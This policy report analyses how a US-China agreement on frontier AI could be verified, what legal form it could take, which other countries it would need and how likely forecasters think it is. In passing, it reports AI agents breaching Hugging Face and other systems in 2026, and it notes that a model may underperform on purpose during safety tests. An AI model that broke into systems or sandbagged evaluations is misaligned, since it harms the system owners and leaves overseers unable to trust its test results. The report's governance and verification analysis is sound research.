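In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 to test whether its current could reveal hidden training. A program learned the current patterns of the chip answering queries and standing idle, without seeing any examples of training. It then detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

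One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate. But if the observed rate held across a data center with 32,000 chips, inspectors would face about 87,000 false alarms a day. They would have to combine readings from many chips and look for patterns that lasted hours. Kimpson also used a small model on a single chip, while frontier training involves thousands of chips working together.

Kimpson also tested a more basic weakness in the method. If an operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records the approved pattern, the program may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Two other 2026 studies that Kimpson summarizes gave their programs examples of training instead. The programs identified training with 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but did much worse against some disguises that were not in the examples.

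### Re-running samples of logged work

A developer can save snapshots of a model during training, along with the data and settings. An inspector can pick a stretch of the run at random, repeat it from one snapshot and check whether the result matches the next snapshot. Suppose a log has 1,000 stretches and the developer invented 50 of them. An inspector who repeats 60 has about a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one false one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The inspector would still need further tests to distinguish a cleverly invented stretch from a real one.

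This exposes a company's most valuable secrets, so the work would have to happen in a data center that both governments trust. In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspecting side supplies and guards the machines, while the inspected side controls the building and limits what information leaves it.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests a way to check compliance without relying on any one set of machines. Network taps would record evidence at existing data centers. Each government would then repeat the work on chips it trusted, and the two would compare results. The paper is a proposal to other researchers, and nobody has built the whole system.

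Even a perfect match would not show what else the chips did. To find out, inspectors would have to add up all the verified work and compare it with what the chips could have done. In a country with 640,000 declared H100s, a 5 percent margin of error would leave the equivalent of 32,000 chips unaccounted for, enough for the whole run in the earlier example. The margin could be larger. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run honestly declared at 10²⁵ operations might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵.

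### Devices on or beside the chips

A chip with suitable security features could record what it ran and sign the record. Baker and colleagues think this could give a more complete picture than any other method, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 newly discovered vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's protective features in 2024. A government with physical control of the chips would have far more ways to attack them than an ordinary hacker. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

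A cheaper option would be to put a small secure processor beside each existing chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Researchers call these devices flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version would take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

Funding so far has been very small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEGs in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware, announced in 2025. The forum post *can hardware save us from software* describes an early prototype from November 2024 but says that no FlexHEG project is now active, which it attributes to weak commercial incentives. That explanation is plausible because a chip buyer gains nothing from a device that reports to a foreign government. The post is undated, so work may have resumed.

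*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recommends using the counters already in chips to check compliance with domestic rules, where operators cooperate, and enclosed processors to check compliance with international ones. The two governments could use the counters at home first and learn how well they work before relying on anything similar abroad.

### Checking tests of closed models

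A conduct agreement on testing would need much less than this. The inspector must confirm that the company tested the model it will release, and neither side wants to give its secrets to the other. A protected area of a chip can run the test and produce a fingerprint of the model. If the released model has the same fingerprint, it is the model that was tested. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version governments could use would take one to four years.

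The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a similar approach. According to Lawfare, all three could inspect the testing code and then run it on private data that none of them had to reveal to the others. This is the closest thing to a working pilot for a conduct agreement. But the three wanted to cooperate, whereas an American test of a Chinese company's model would have to work even if the operator tried to cheat.

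A genuine test can still give the wrong result if the developer makes the model perform badly on purpose or the tester does not know how to bring out its full abilities. Both are problems in the science of testing, and more secure chips would not solve them.

### Staff and spies

Training a frontier model takes many people, and any of them might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. Inspectors could interview staff in private and compare their answers, and governments could offer whistleblowers rewards and asylum. Staff could also expose attempts to deceive the technical checks, such as a secret change to a chip's design.

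These methods are ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. A government could give a secret project to a few carefully chosen people and watch them closely. That would be easier in China, where employees have less protection from the state, although American military programs have kept secrets for years too. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people involved. AI agents do a growing share of the work at leading companies, so interviews will probably reveal less in 2029 than they would today.

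Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and track purchases of chips and power equipment without the other side's permission. In 2009, American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building an underground uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, which their agencies had been watching for years. Spying can find a hidden site, but a government may be reluctant to show its evidence if that would expose a source.

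### What makes verification harder over time

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the number needed halved each year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take 4,000 in three years. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could block a given level of ability indefinitely. They think verification should monitor the newest abilities while governments prepare defenses against them.

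Developers are also getting better at training a model across several sites. That could let them combine data centers that each look too small to matter, so inspectors might have to monitor sites with only a few hundred or a few thousand chips. But a more scattered project would need more people and equipment, which would give informants a better chance of noticing it.

Millions of chips entered use before anyone kept an international register. A country could declare most of its chips and hide the rest, and the other side could check the declaration only against sales records and intelligence. Smuggling makes China's stock especially hard to check, because buyers of smuggled chips have a strong reason to destroy the paperwork.

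Military sites may be the hardest political problem. Neither government would want foreign inspectors near classified computers, but exempting those sites would give both countries an obvious place to do forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centers away from military bases and ordinary computing. Governments could follow this advice for new data centers, but they would have to move existing military chips or leave them out of the count.

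Research is also hard to check because it can use much less compute than a final training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a country could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and use the results in a larger run on monitored chips. AI companies could scan their own systems for such research fairly easily, but proving to foreign inspectors that the scan covered everything would be much harder.

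### What could be ready by the end of 2029

If both governments began now with the determination that Scher and Thiergart assume, then by the end of 2027 they could have registers, chip counts, interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and slow links between groups of chips in the largest data centers. Guarded entrances and power sensors could follow in 2028. On the same estimates, remote location checks would be ready between late 2028 and late 2030, and re-running samples would be possible between late 2027 and late 2031.

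If someone paid for the work to start now, devices beside the chips would be ready between late 2028 and late 2031. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart put the low end of their range for these devices at two years, and two years later no version is ready for use. Their forecast may still be sound, because it assumed an effort that governments did not make. The United States and China could each begin before they agree on any limit, by testing prototypes in their own data centers and inviting experts to try to break them.

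Some ways of checking compliance will almost certainly not be ready by the end of 2029. New chips with security that both countries trust would take three to five years to develop, and replacing most existing chips with them would take more than another year. Checks on research will remain weak, neither side will be able to rule out a hidden cluster of several thousand chips, and neither is likely to let inspectors into its military data centers.

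A cap of 10²⁷ operations is therefore much easier to verify than one of 10²⁴. A 90-day run above the higher cap would need about 71,000 B200s and 130 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from satellites, suppliers and staff. But the higher cap would not restrain developers who can already build frontier models with far less compute.

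## Choosing a legal form and bringing in other countries

Trump can make a promise to Xi without anyone's approval, but he cannot make his successor keep it. More durable agreements take longer and usually need votes in Congress. Some agreements would also need other countries to cooperate, because those countries make most of the best chips and host data centers that Chinese companies use.

### Four legal forms

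A joint statement is a single text that both governments publish. Even that would be a small advance on AI, because Washington and Beijing have so far issued separate accounts. A longer political commitment can set out detailed duties and deadlines, but it also has no legal force. Neither needs a vote in either country. Since 2023, however, the State Department has had to send Congress any non-binding document likely to affect foreign policy significantly, generally by the end of the following month. The law exempts documents that the Pentagon or an intelligence agency makes under its own authority, so Congress might never receive a military understanding about AI.

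More than nine in ten binding US international agreements are executive agreements. The State Department first checks whether the president already has the power to make the agreement. If he does, he needs no vote. If he doesn't, Congress can approve the agreement by ordinary law, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. An alert channel would probably fall within his existing powers, as the 1988 agreement on missile launch notices did. Russia kept to that agreement after suspending New START.

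A rule that forced American companies to test or cap their models would probably need a new law. Another obstacle is the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, which bars the government from binding itself to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Nobody has settled whether an AI model counts as an armament, but a cap that covered the Pentagon would raise that question.

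A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. If the Democrats have 54 seats, they will need 13 Republican votes. New START got 13 in December 2010, eight months after Obama signed it. The Senate can also take years and then reject a treaty, as it did with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must approve treaties and important agreements, including any that conflict with Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve lesser agreements. The Standing Committee has about 170 members, usually meets every two months and decides by a majority of all its members. It rarely rejects what the leadership sends it, so the vote would add months at most.

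| Form | Steps in Washington | Steps in Beijing | Usual time once the text is ready | How a new president could leave in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | President's approval; report to Congress if significant | Xi's approval | Days | Ignore it |
| Detailed political commitment | The same | Xi's approval | Days or weeks | Announce it the same day |
| Executive agreement | State Department review; report to Congress; a law if the president lacks the power | State Council or Standing Committee | Weeks, or many months if Congress must vote | Give the notice the text requires |
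| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Standing Committee | Eight months to several years | Give notice, unless Congress has restricted withdrawal |

A treaty is less permanent than the difficulty of ratifying it suggests. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice without a Senate vote. But Congress could make an AI treaty harder to leave, as it did with NATO in 2023, when it barred presidents from withdrawing without either an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

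An agreement's withdrawal rules can matter more than its legal form. On September 3, 2016, China and the United States joined the Paris climate agreement, China with its Standing Committee's approval and the United States by executive agreement. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. The agreement barred countries from giving notice of withdrawal for three years after it took effect and then required them to wait another year, so the United States did not get out until November 2020. It rejoined under Biden three months later.

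An AI agreement that took effect in July 2028 with the same clause would legally bind the United States until July 2032. But Trump stopped carrying out American climate promises long before the exit took effect, and a president could also stop carrying out promises on AI. A long wait to withdraw would also be dangerous in an agreement that limits AI development, because a country that caught the other cheating would need to resume development quickly. The text could waive the wait after a proven breach.

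### What the Iran agreement's quick form cost

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and international inspectors would check that it complied. The text was 159 pages long, but nobody signed it. The State Department told Congress that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and rested on political commitments.

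That form let Obama proceed despite strong opposition. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal, two short of the 60 needed. On May 8, 2018, Trump withdrew, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. He needed no vote, and there was no notice period. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

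Leaving a treaty would have taken longer, but Obama was 25 votes short of getting one. He had to choose between a fragile deal and none, and a president who wanted a cap on AI would probably face the same choice. Weak support hurt the deal as much as its legal form did. If a dozen Republican senators had backed it, leaving would have been politically harder for Trump.

The deal also required the president to renew sanctions waivers every few months, which gave Trump regular occasions to quit. A short, renewable pause would suit two governments that distrust each other, but it would have the same weakness. The governments could reduce that weakness by letting the pause continue automatically after a clean inspection, so that a president would have to act to end it.

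Some steps in a limits agreement could not be reversed if the United States withdrew. For example, if China told inspectors where its AI data centers were, the United States would still have that list after a withdrawal in 2029. China would therefore have good reason to insist that both countries hand over such lists at the same time.

### When non-binding promises last

Defenders of political commitments reply that some have outlived treaties. The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the United States and China set out their positions on Taiwan, is not legally binding, but both countries still cite it. In 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced parallel cuts that took thousands of short-range nuclear weapons out of service, with no treaty or inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union also largely kept to the limits in SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the Senate never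 approved, until Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

In these cases, each government had its own reasons for restraint or could see much of what the other was doing. Satellites could count missile silos, for example. The Lima promise on nuclear weapons is similar. But a secret AI training run is harder to detect than a silo, and a government would be more tempted to carry one out than to keep a warhead it didn't want, so these examples give little support to a non-binding cap on AI.

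A short executive agreement for the incident channel would be worth the extra weeks it would take. It would give the operators a legal instruction to keep working after January 2029, and a new president would have to decide to end it instead of letting it lapse.

### The United Nations and China's new organization

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments discuss it. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries to Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, and the next will meet in New York in May 2027. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted rules based on human rights, which the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention. Governments offered few ideas about where to handle threats to peace and security.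 Access to AI was the most promising subject for agreement, but an agreement on it would do little to restrain either superpower.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, including Americans and Chinese. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. In September, the panel examined that summer's breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says loss of control means that "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The incident channel still lacks such a definition, and Washington and Beijing could adopt one from the panel more easily than from each other.

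The UN's AI panel cannot require governments to do anything. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) argues that the panel needs both political backing and scientific independence, and it lacks American backing. The United States opposed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the Security Council the day before it launched in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the panel's members.

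China, by contrast, has backed the idea of an AI institution within the UN framework since October 2023, as MIRI notes. It has also founded its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China and 28 other countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and many African and Asian countries, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026 (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more had joined by August, but WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, 2026). Vietnam and Iran were among the countries that signed on July 31 (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

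The United States does not belong to WAICO. The organization's published aims are broad and include no cap on development. It could help China extend a later agreement to its partners, but Washington is unlikely to accept a body headquartered in Shanghai as a neutral inspector.

### The summits and the talks on military AI

A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that AI's risks called for international cooperation. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to publish safety frameworks. Fifty-eight countries, including China, endorsed the Paris statement of 2025, but the United States and Britain refused, according to Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*. In New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United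 States and China, endorsed a statement that contained no firm commitments. The United States seems willing to sign general principles as long as they don't require it to do anything.

Support for rules on military AI has shrunk. Both countries endorsed a call for responsible use in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, the United States endorsed a more detailed text and China did not. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, Trump and Xi have privately agreed to something they would not sign in a larger group.

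Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The members decide by consensus, so one country can block a text. They adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019 but have not agreed on a treaty. In November 2025, 156 countries voted in a UN committee to press for progress, while the United States and Russia were among the five that voted against. China said in 2018 that it favored a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition of these weapons was narrow, requiring for instance that nobody be able to switch them off, so the ban might not cover any weapon an army would want.

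The Council of Europe, a human rights organization, has produced a binding AI treaty. It took five years to get from feasibility study to signing, according to the dates in Invezz's *US, Britain, and EU sign first international AI treaty for responsible development* (2024). The EU ratified it in May 2026, while Canada and Japan had only signed it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The Biden administration signed it, but the United States has not ratified it. China has not signed it, and the treaty does not cover national defense.

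| Forum | Participants | Main result by late 2026 | American position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Nearly 170 countries | One session; no commitments | Opposed |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Preliminary report; brief on loss of control | Voted against its members |
| WAICO | 37 countries by August | Founding agreement | Not a member |
| AI summits | Up to 86 endorsing countries | Non-binding statements | Endorsed most, but not Paris |
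| Military AI summits | 85 countries in 2026 | Non-binding principles | Did not sign in 2026 |
| Weapons convention | More than 120 countries | Guiding principles | Opposes new binding rules |
| Council of Europe treaty | Mostly European countries | Binding treaty on human rights | Signed, not ratified |

Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen made a change in the American position look unlikely. Reports differ on what he rejected. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) says he vowed to block any "globalist regulation". In the White House press pool's version, quoted in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he rejected "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". The first wording leaves room for a deal with China alone, which needs no global body. The second would also exclude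 strict rules that he and Xi wrote themselves. An American negotiator should plan for the second, since Trump has objected to caps in any setting.

### Two countries first

The most common proposal is for the United States and China to agree first and for other countries to join later. The main reason, given in Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), is that the two countries dominate chips, computing and AI. Agreement is also more likely with fewer governments. If ten governments each had a 90 percent chance of accepting a text, and their decisions were independent, the chance of all ten accepting it would be only 35 percent.

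In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other countries won changes, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Washington and Beijing could likewise start by publishing identical texts on AI.

Countries that had no part in the drafting may resent the result, as China and France resented the 1963 test ban. The Next Web (2026) similarly criticizes the G7 for not consulting developing countries on its "trusted partner" framework for AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi has told WAICO's members much the same, so a private deal with Washington could embarrass him.

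An agreement open to any country on equal terms would answer some of this criticism without creating the global regulator that Trump opposes. But wider membership would not protect it from an American withdrawal. Trump left the Iran deal even though seven countries had joined it and a Security Council resolution had endorsed it.

### The countries an agreement could not do without

The United States and China can exchange incident alerts without involving a third country. A promise on nuclear weapons would also work between the two of them, though it would be worth more if Russia, Britain and France joined. An agreement on limits depends on other countries from the start.

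The countries that supply chips matter most. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with them, and Japan supplies essential materials and equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits and which China has been unable to buy since 2019 (Asia Times, 2026). To follow each new chip from the factory, inspectors would need access in Taiwan and South Korea before they visited data centers in the United States.

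Beijing would not let Taiwan sign as a state, but nuclear inspections offer a precedent for including it another way. The International Atomic Energy Agency expelled Taiwan's government in favor of Beijing's in the early 1970s, yet its inspectors check Taiwan's reactors under an arrangement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC's factories without settling Taiwan's status.

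The next countries to bring in are those that host data centers, because companies could move forbidden training there. Chinese companies already train models in Southeast Asia. Washington and Beijing could apply a cap to their companies wherever they operate, but inspectors would still need the host country's permission to enter. Washington has leverage over hosts that want Nvidia chips, but less over those that could buy from Huawei. Indonesia and Brazil belong to WAICO and also need American licenses for many advanced chips, so Washington and Beijing would both have to persuade them. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would matter too, because they are building large data centers with American chips.

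Developers in other countries are a smaller problem at first. Google's London laboratory belongs to an American company, and France's Mistral is well behind the frontier. But a long halt in the United States and China would give companies elsewhere time to catch up. The two governments could slow them by controlling their supply of chips, if Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands cooperated.

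## Estimating how long an agreement takes and how likely it is

Leaders can approve a joint statement in days, but negotiating the text usually takes far longer. The table lists eight earlier agreements. The first five were mainly between the United States and the Soviet Union, the next two had many members, including the United States and China, and the last is the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima. A limits agreement here means one that caps or bans what a country may build or produce.

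| Agreement | Kind | Talks began | Signed or announced | Took force | Months from talks to signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Communication | December 1962 | June 1963 | June 1963 | 6 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Conduct | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 57 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Conduct | October 1971 | May 1972 | May 1972 | 7 |
| SALT I, on long-range missiles | Limits | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 30 |
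| INF Treaty, on shorter-range missiles | Limits | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 72 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Limits | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 154 |
| Montreal Protocol, on the ozone layer | Limits | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 9 |
| US-China nuclear statement | Conduct | November 2023 | November 2024 | Not legally binding | 12 |

The test ban counts as a conduct agreement because it banned explosions in the air, in space and under water but let both countries keep developing weapons by testing underground. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

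Governments concluded five of the eight agreements, or 63 percent, within 36 months of opening talks. These were the only communication agreement, two of the three conduct agreements and two of the four limits agreements. Eight cases are far too few for a reliable rate, and the limits agreements alone took anywhere from nine months to almost thirteen years.

The result also depends on the starting date. President Lyndon Johnson proposed missile talks in early 1967, more than five years before SALT I. The United States suggested talks on incidents at sea in April 1968, and governments began negotiating about the ozone layer in January 1982. If we count from those dates, only the hotline and the Lima promise took less than 36 months. The longer count is the better guide to how long an AI cap would take, since neither government has publicly proposed one to the other.

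The table omits talks that failed. NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated over troop cuts in Europe from 1973 to 1989 without reaching an agreement. Talks on inspections for biological weapons ran from 1995 until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried and failed to agree on a full ban on nuclear tests from 1977 to 1980. Adding just these three would reduce the share of talks concluded within 36 months to five of eleven, or 45 percent.

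AI also changes faster than missiles did, and missiles changed too fast for SALT I. In 1970, during the talks, the United States began deploying missiles that each carried several separately aimed warheads. SALT I froze the number of launchers but did not limit warheads, so both arsenals kept growing. An AI agreement that took 30 months to negotiate could miss a similar change.

The ozone talks resemble the AI case in that private companies made the product. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, came out for international limits in 1986, and some AI companies now support international limits on AI. However, DuPont could hope to sell substitutes, while an AI company that stopped developing more capable models would have nothing equivalent to sell.

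### Whether rivals agree only after a fright

The Cuban Missile Crisis ended on October 28, 1962. The two governments signed the hotline agreement less than eight months later and settled the text of the test ban on July 25, 1963, just under nine months after the crisis. McGuire relies partly on this sequence to argue for pressure on China.

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important messages, and a hotline was an obvious remedy. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958 but were stuck on inspections, with Washington asking for seven a year and Moscow offering three. They reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. The crisis helped them finish a negotiation that was already well advanced, whereas the United States and China would have no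 draft cap to finish if an AI scare came in 2027.

The other agreements in the table give the theory less support. No single crisis led to SALT I. A NATO exercise alarmed Moscow in November 1983, but the Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks that same month, and the INF Treaty took four more years. No emergency preceded the Lima promise. It followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Rivals can agree without a crisis, though a crisis may speed them up.

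Dangerous incidents have done little to help the United States and China reach agreements. In April 2001, an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. The two countries did not agree on a direct telephone link between their militaries until 2008. Each blamed the other for the collision, so it did more to increase distrust than to create a sense of shared danger.

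The 1986 Chernobyl disaster is probably a better guide to an AI accident. Swedish monitors detected the radiation before Moscow announced anything. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbors. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it on the first day. A convention on how to run nuclear plants safely did not open for signature until 1994. After an AI accident, governments might likewise agree on rules for alerts within months but take years to agree on rules for developers.

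A week and a half before the September 2026 summit, Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a possible opening on the most dangerous risks. The summit then produced the incident channel. The summer's break-ins by AI agents may have helped, but Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks. The Center for American Progress thinks a letter signed by leading AI developers should itself get policymakers' attention in both countries. The ozone case suggests that warnings alone work slowly. Scientists first warned about ozone-depleting chemicals in 1974, but governments didn't agree on limits until 1987, two years after scientists discovered the ozone hole.

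A Council on Foreign Relations survey, which drew 362 responses between April 30 and June 16, 2026, supports a modest version of the crisis theory. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that more than 70 percent of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make international governance more coherent by 2035. Only 9 percent expected little effect. The questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, specified an accident with international repercussions within three years, which nearly matches the three-year window. But 53 percent thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment governance. A cyberattack by an AI agent could look like an accident to one government and an attack to the other, so it could make governance either more coherent or more fragmented.

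*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal's summary of the survey, calls an accident "the most likely trigger for change". But respondents rated the effect of each event, not which one was most likely to bring change, so the survey does not show that an accident would produce a US-China agreement. A plurality thought that if a binding framework emerged by 2035, a US-China agreement would be its most likely source, though Brandt and Segal called such an agreement "a dim prospect". Most of the respondents who gave a location were in North America and only 3 percent were in East Asia, so the survey provides little evidence of how Beijing would react.

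A very serious AI accident is unlikely to happen before the end of 2029. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 16 to 18 percent chance by 2031, and the chance before the end of 2029 would be lower.

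An incident does not have to be that deadly to frighten leaders, however. Enemy fire killed one American in the Cuban missile crisis, far below the institute's threshold, but leaders reacted to what had nearly happened. An AI system that came close to shutting down power grids in both countries might do more for an agreement than one that killed 50 people in a third country. Both governments would also have to be alarmed. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and charts*, a forum report written at the Bristol AI Safety Centre, examines whether the United States and China could each have a "risk awareness moment" before an agreement came too late to help.

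### What forecasters expect

Early work by professional forecasters covered the risks in the relationship but not the chance of an agreement. In September 2022, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to estimate the dangers of AI in nuclear systems. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports a median forecast of a 19 percent chance of a deadly air or sea incident between the two countries' forces before 2028. The forecasters also gave a 27 percent chance that China would take deadly military action in contested territory in that period. Either event could halt AI talks for months or years.

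Metaculus has since asked its users directly about an agreement. On June 4, 2026, they forecast a 9 percent chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. Two other Metaculus questions are about a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers whether both countries will belong to one, while *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* covers only whether both will have signed one. Later forecasts for both questions come from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*.

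| Wording | Deadline | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to limit frontier AI (Metaculus) | Before 2029 | June 2026 | 144 | 9% |
| Both party to a treaty (Metaculus) | 2030 | October 2024 | – | 20% |
| Both party to a treaty (Metaculus) | 2030 | July 2025 | – | 19% |
| Both party to a treaty (Metaculus) | 2030 | October 2025 | 22 | 16% |
| Treaty signed by both (Metaculus) | Before 2030 | January 2025 | 19 | 35% |
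| Treaty signed by both (Metaculus) | Before 2030 | October 2025 | 26 | 26% |

In October 2025, forecasters put the chance of signing a treaty at 26 percent and the chance of membership in one at 16 percent. Signing should be more likely because a country can sign a treaty and never ratify it. The words "or monitors" raise both figures because a treaty that only required countries to report large training runs might count. An agreement that had to limit development should be less likely, and the 9 percent figure also has a deadline a year earlier.

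The forecasts declined partly because the deadline got closer. If the chance of signing were the same every month, a forecast of 35 percent in January 2025 would fall to about 31 percent by October. It fell to 26 percent, so forecasters seem to have become more pessimistic, although a few people joining can shift the forecast of a group this small. The forecast for membership fell from 20 to 16 percent, which is about what the passage of time alone would produce.

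The 9 percent forecast is the most useful because it is the most recent and has the most participants. Assuming the chance is spread evenly over time, moving the deadline to the end of 2029 raises it to about 10 percent. The forecast predates both the September summit, which made AI talks regular, and Trump's renewed opposition to joint rules.

Users of the prediction market Manifold bet play money, and the price serves as a forecast. In March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* showed a 6 percent chance that the two countries would sign an agreement before 2027 restricting frontier research to reduce the risk of extinction. The same monthly rate over three years would imply a chance of about 21 percent, twice the adjusted Metaculus figure. The market had only about ten traders, and small markets often overprice unlikely events. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium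 on frontier AGI development*, which requires serious enforcement, stood at 23 percent in the same month, but its deadline is the end of 2033.

A market price is also uninformative if nobody has traded. In May, a market on whether the official dialogue would commit to a shared safety benchmark by the end of 2027 stood at 25 percent, but it had no trades. The automated system that wrote the question estimated the chance at 7 percent, according to Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026). The rules require both governments to endorse a named set of tests at a senior level, and an agreement to recognize each other's separate standards would not count. The system rated a vague statement on safety as much more likely.

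Under strict wording, even the two leaders' declaration on nuclear weapons in Lima might not have counted as an agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander note that it "did not amount to a formal agreement". Depending on the wording, one could fairly say that the two countries have already agreed on AI, or that the chance they will is below 10 percent.

### A timetable for a conduct agreement

None of these forecasts covers the kind of conduct agreement that negotiators are most likely to attempt next. One way to estimate its chance is to divide the work into steps, judge how likely each step is if the earlier ones succeed, and multiply those probabilities. The durations and chances below are illustrative. They are for a political commitment by both governments to require developers to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before publishing its weights. Work is assumed to start in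 December 2026.

| Step | Months | Chance if earlier steps succeed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and Xi tell officials to negotiate it | 3 | 60% | 60% |
| Each side names a lead agency, and they agree on the tests | 9 | 65% | 39% |
| They settle what China gets in return | 6 | 55% | 21% |
| No dispute suspends the talks for too long | – | 85% | 18% |
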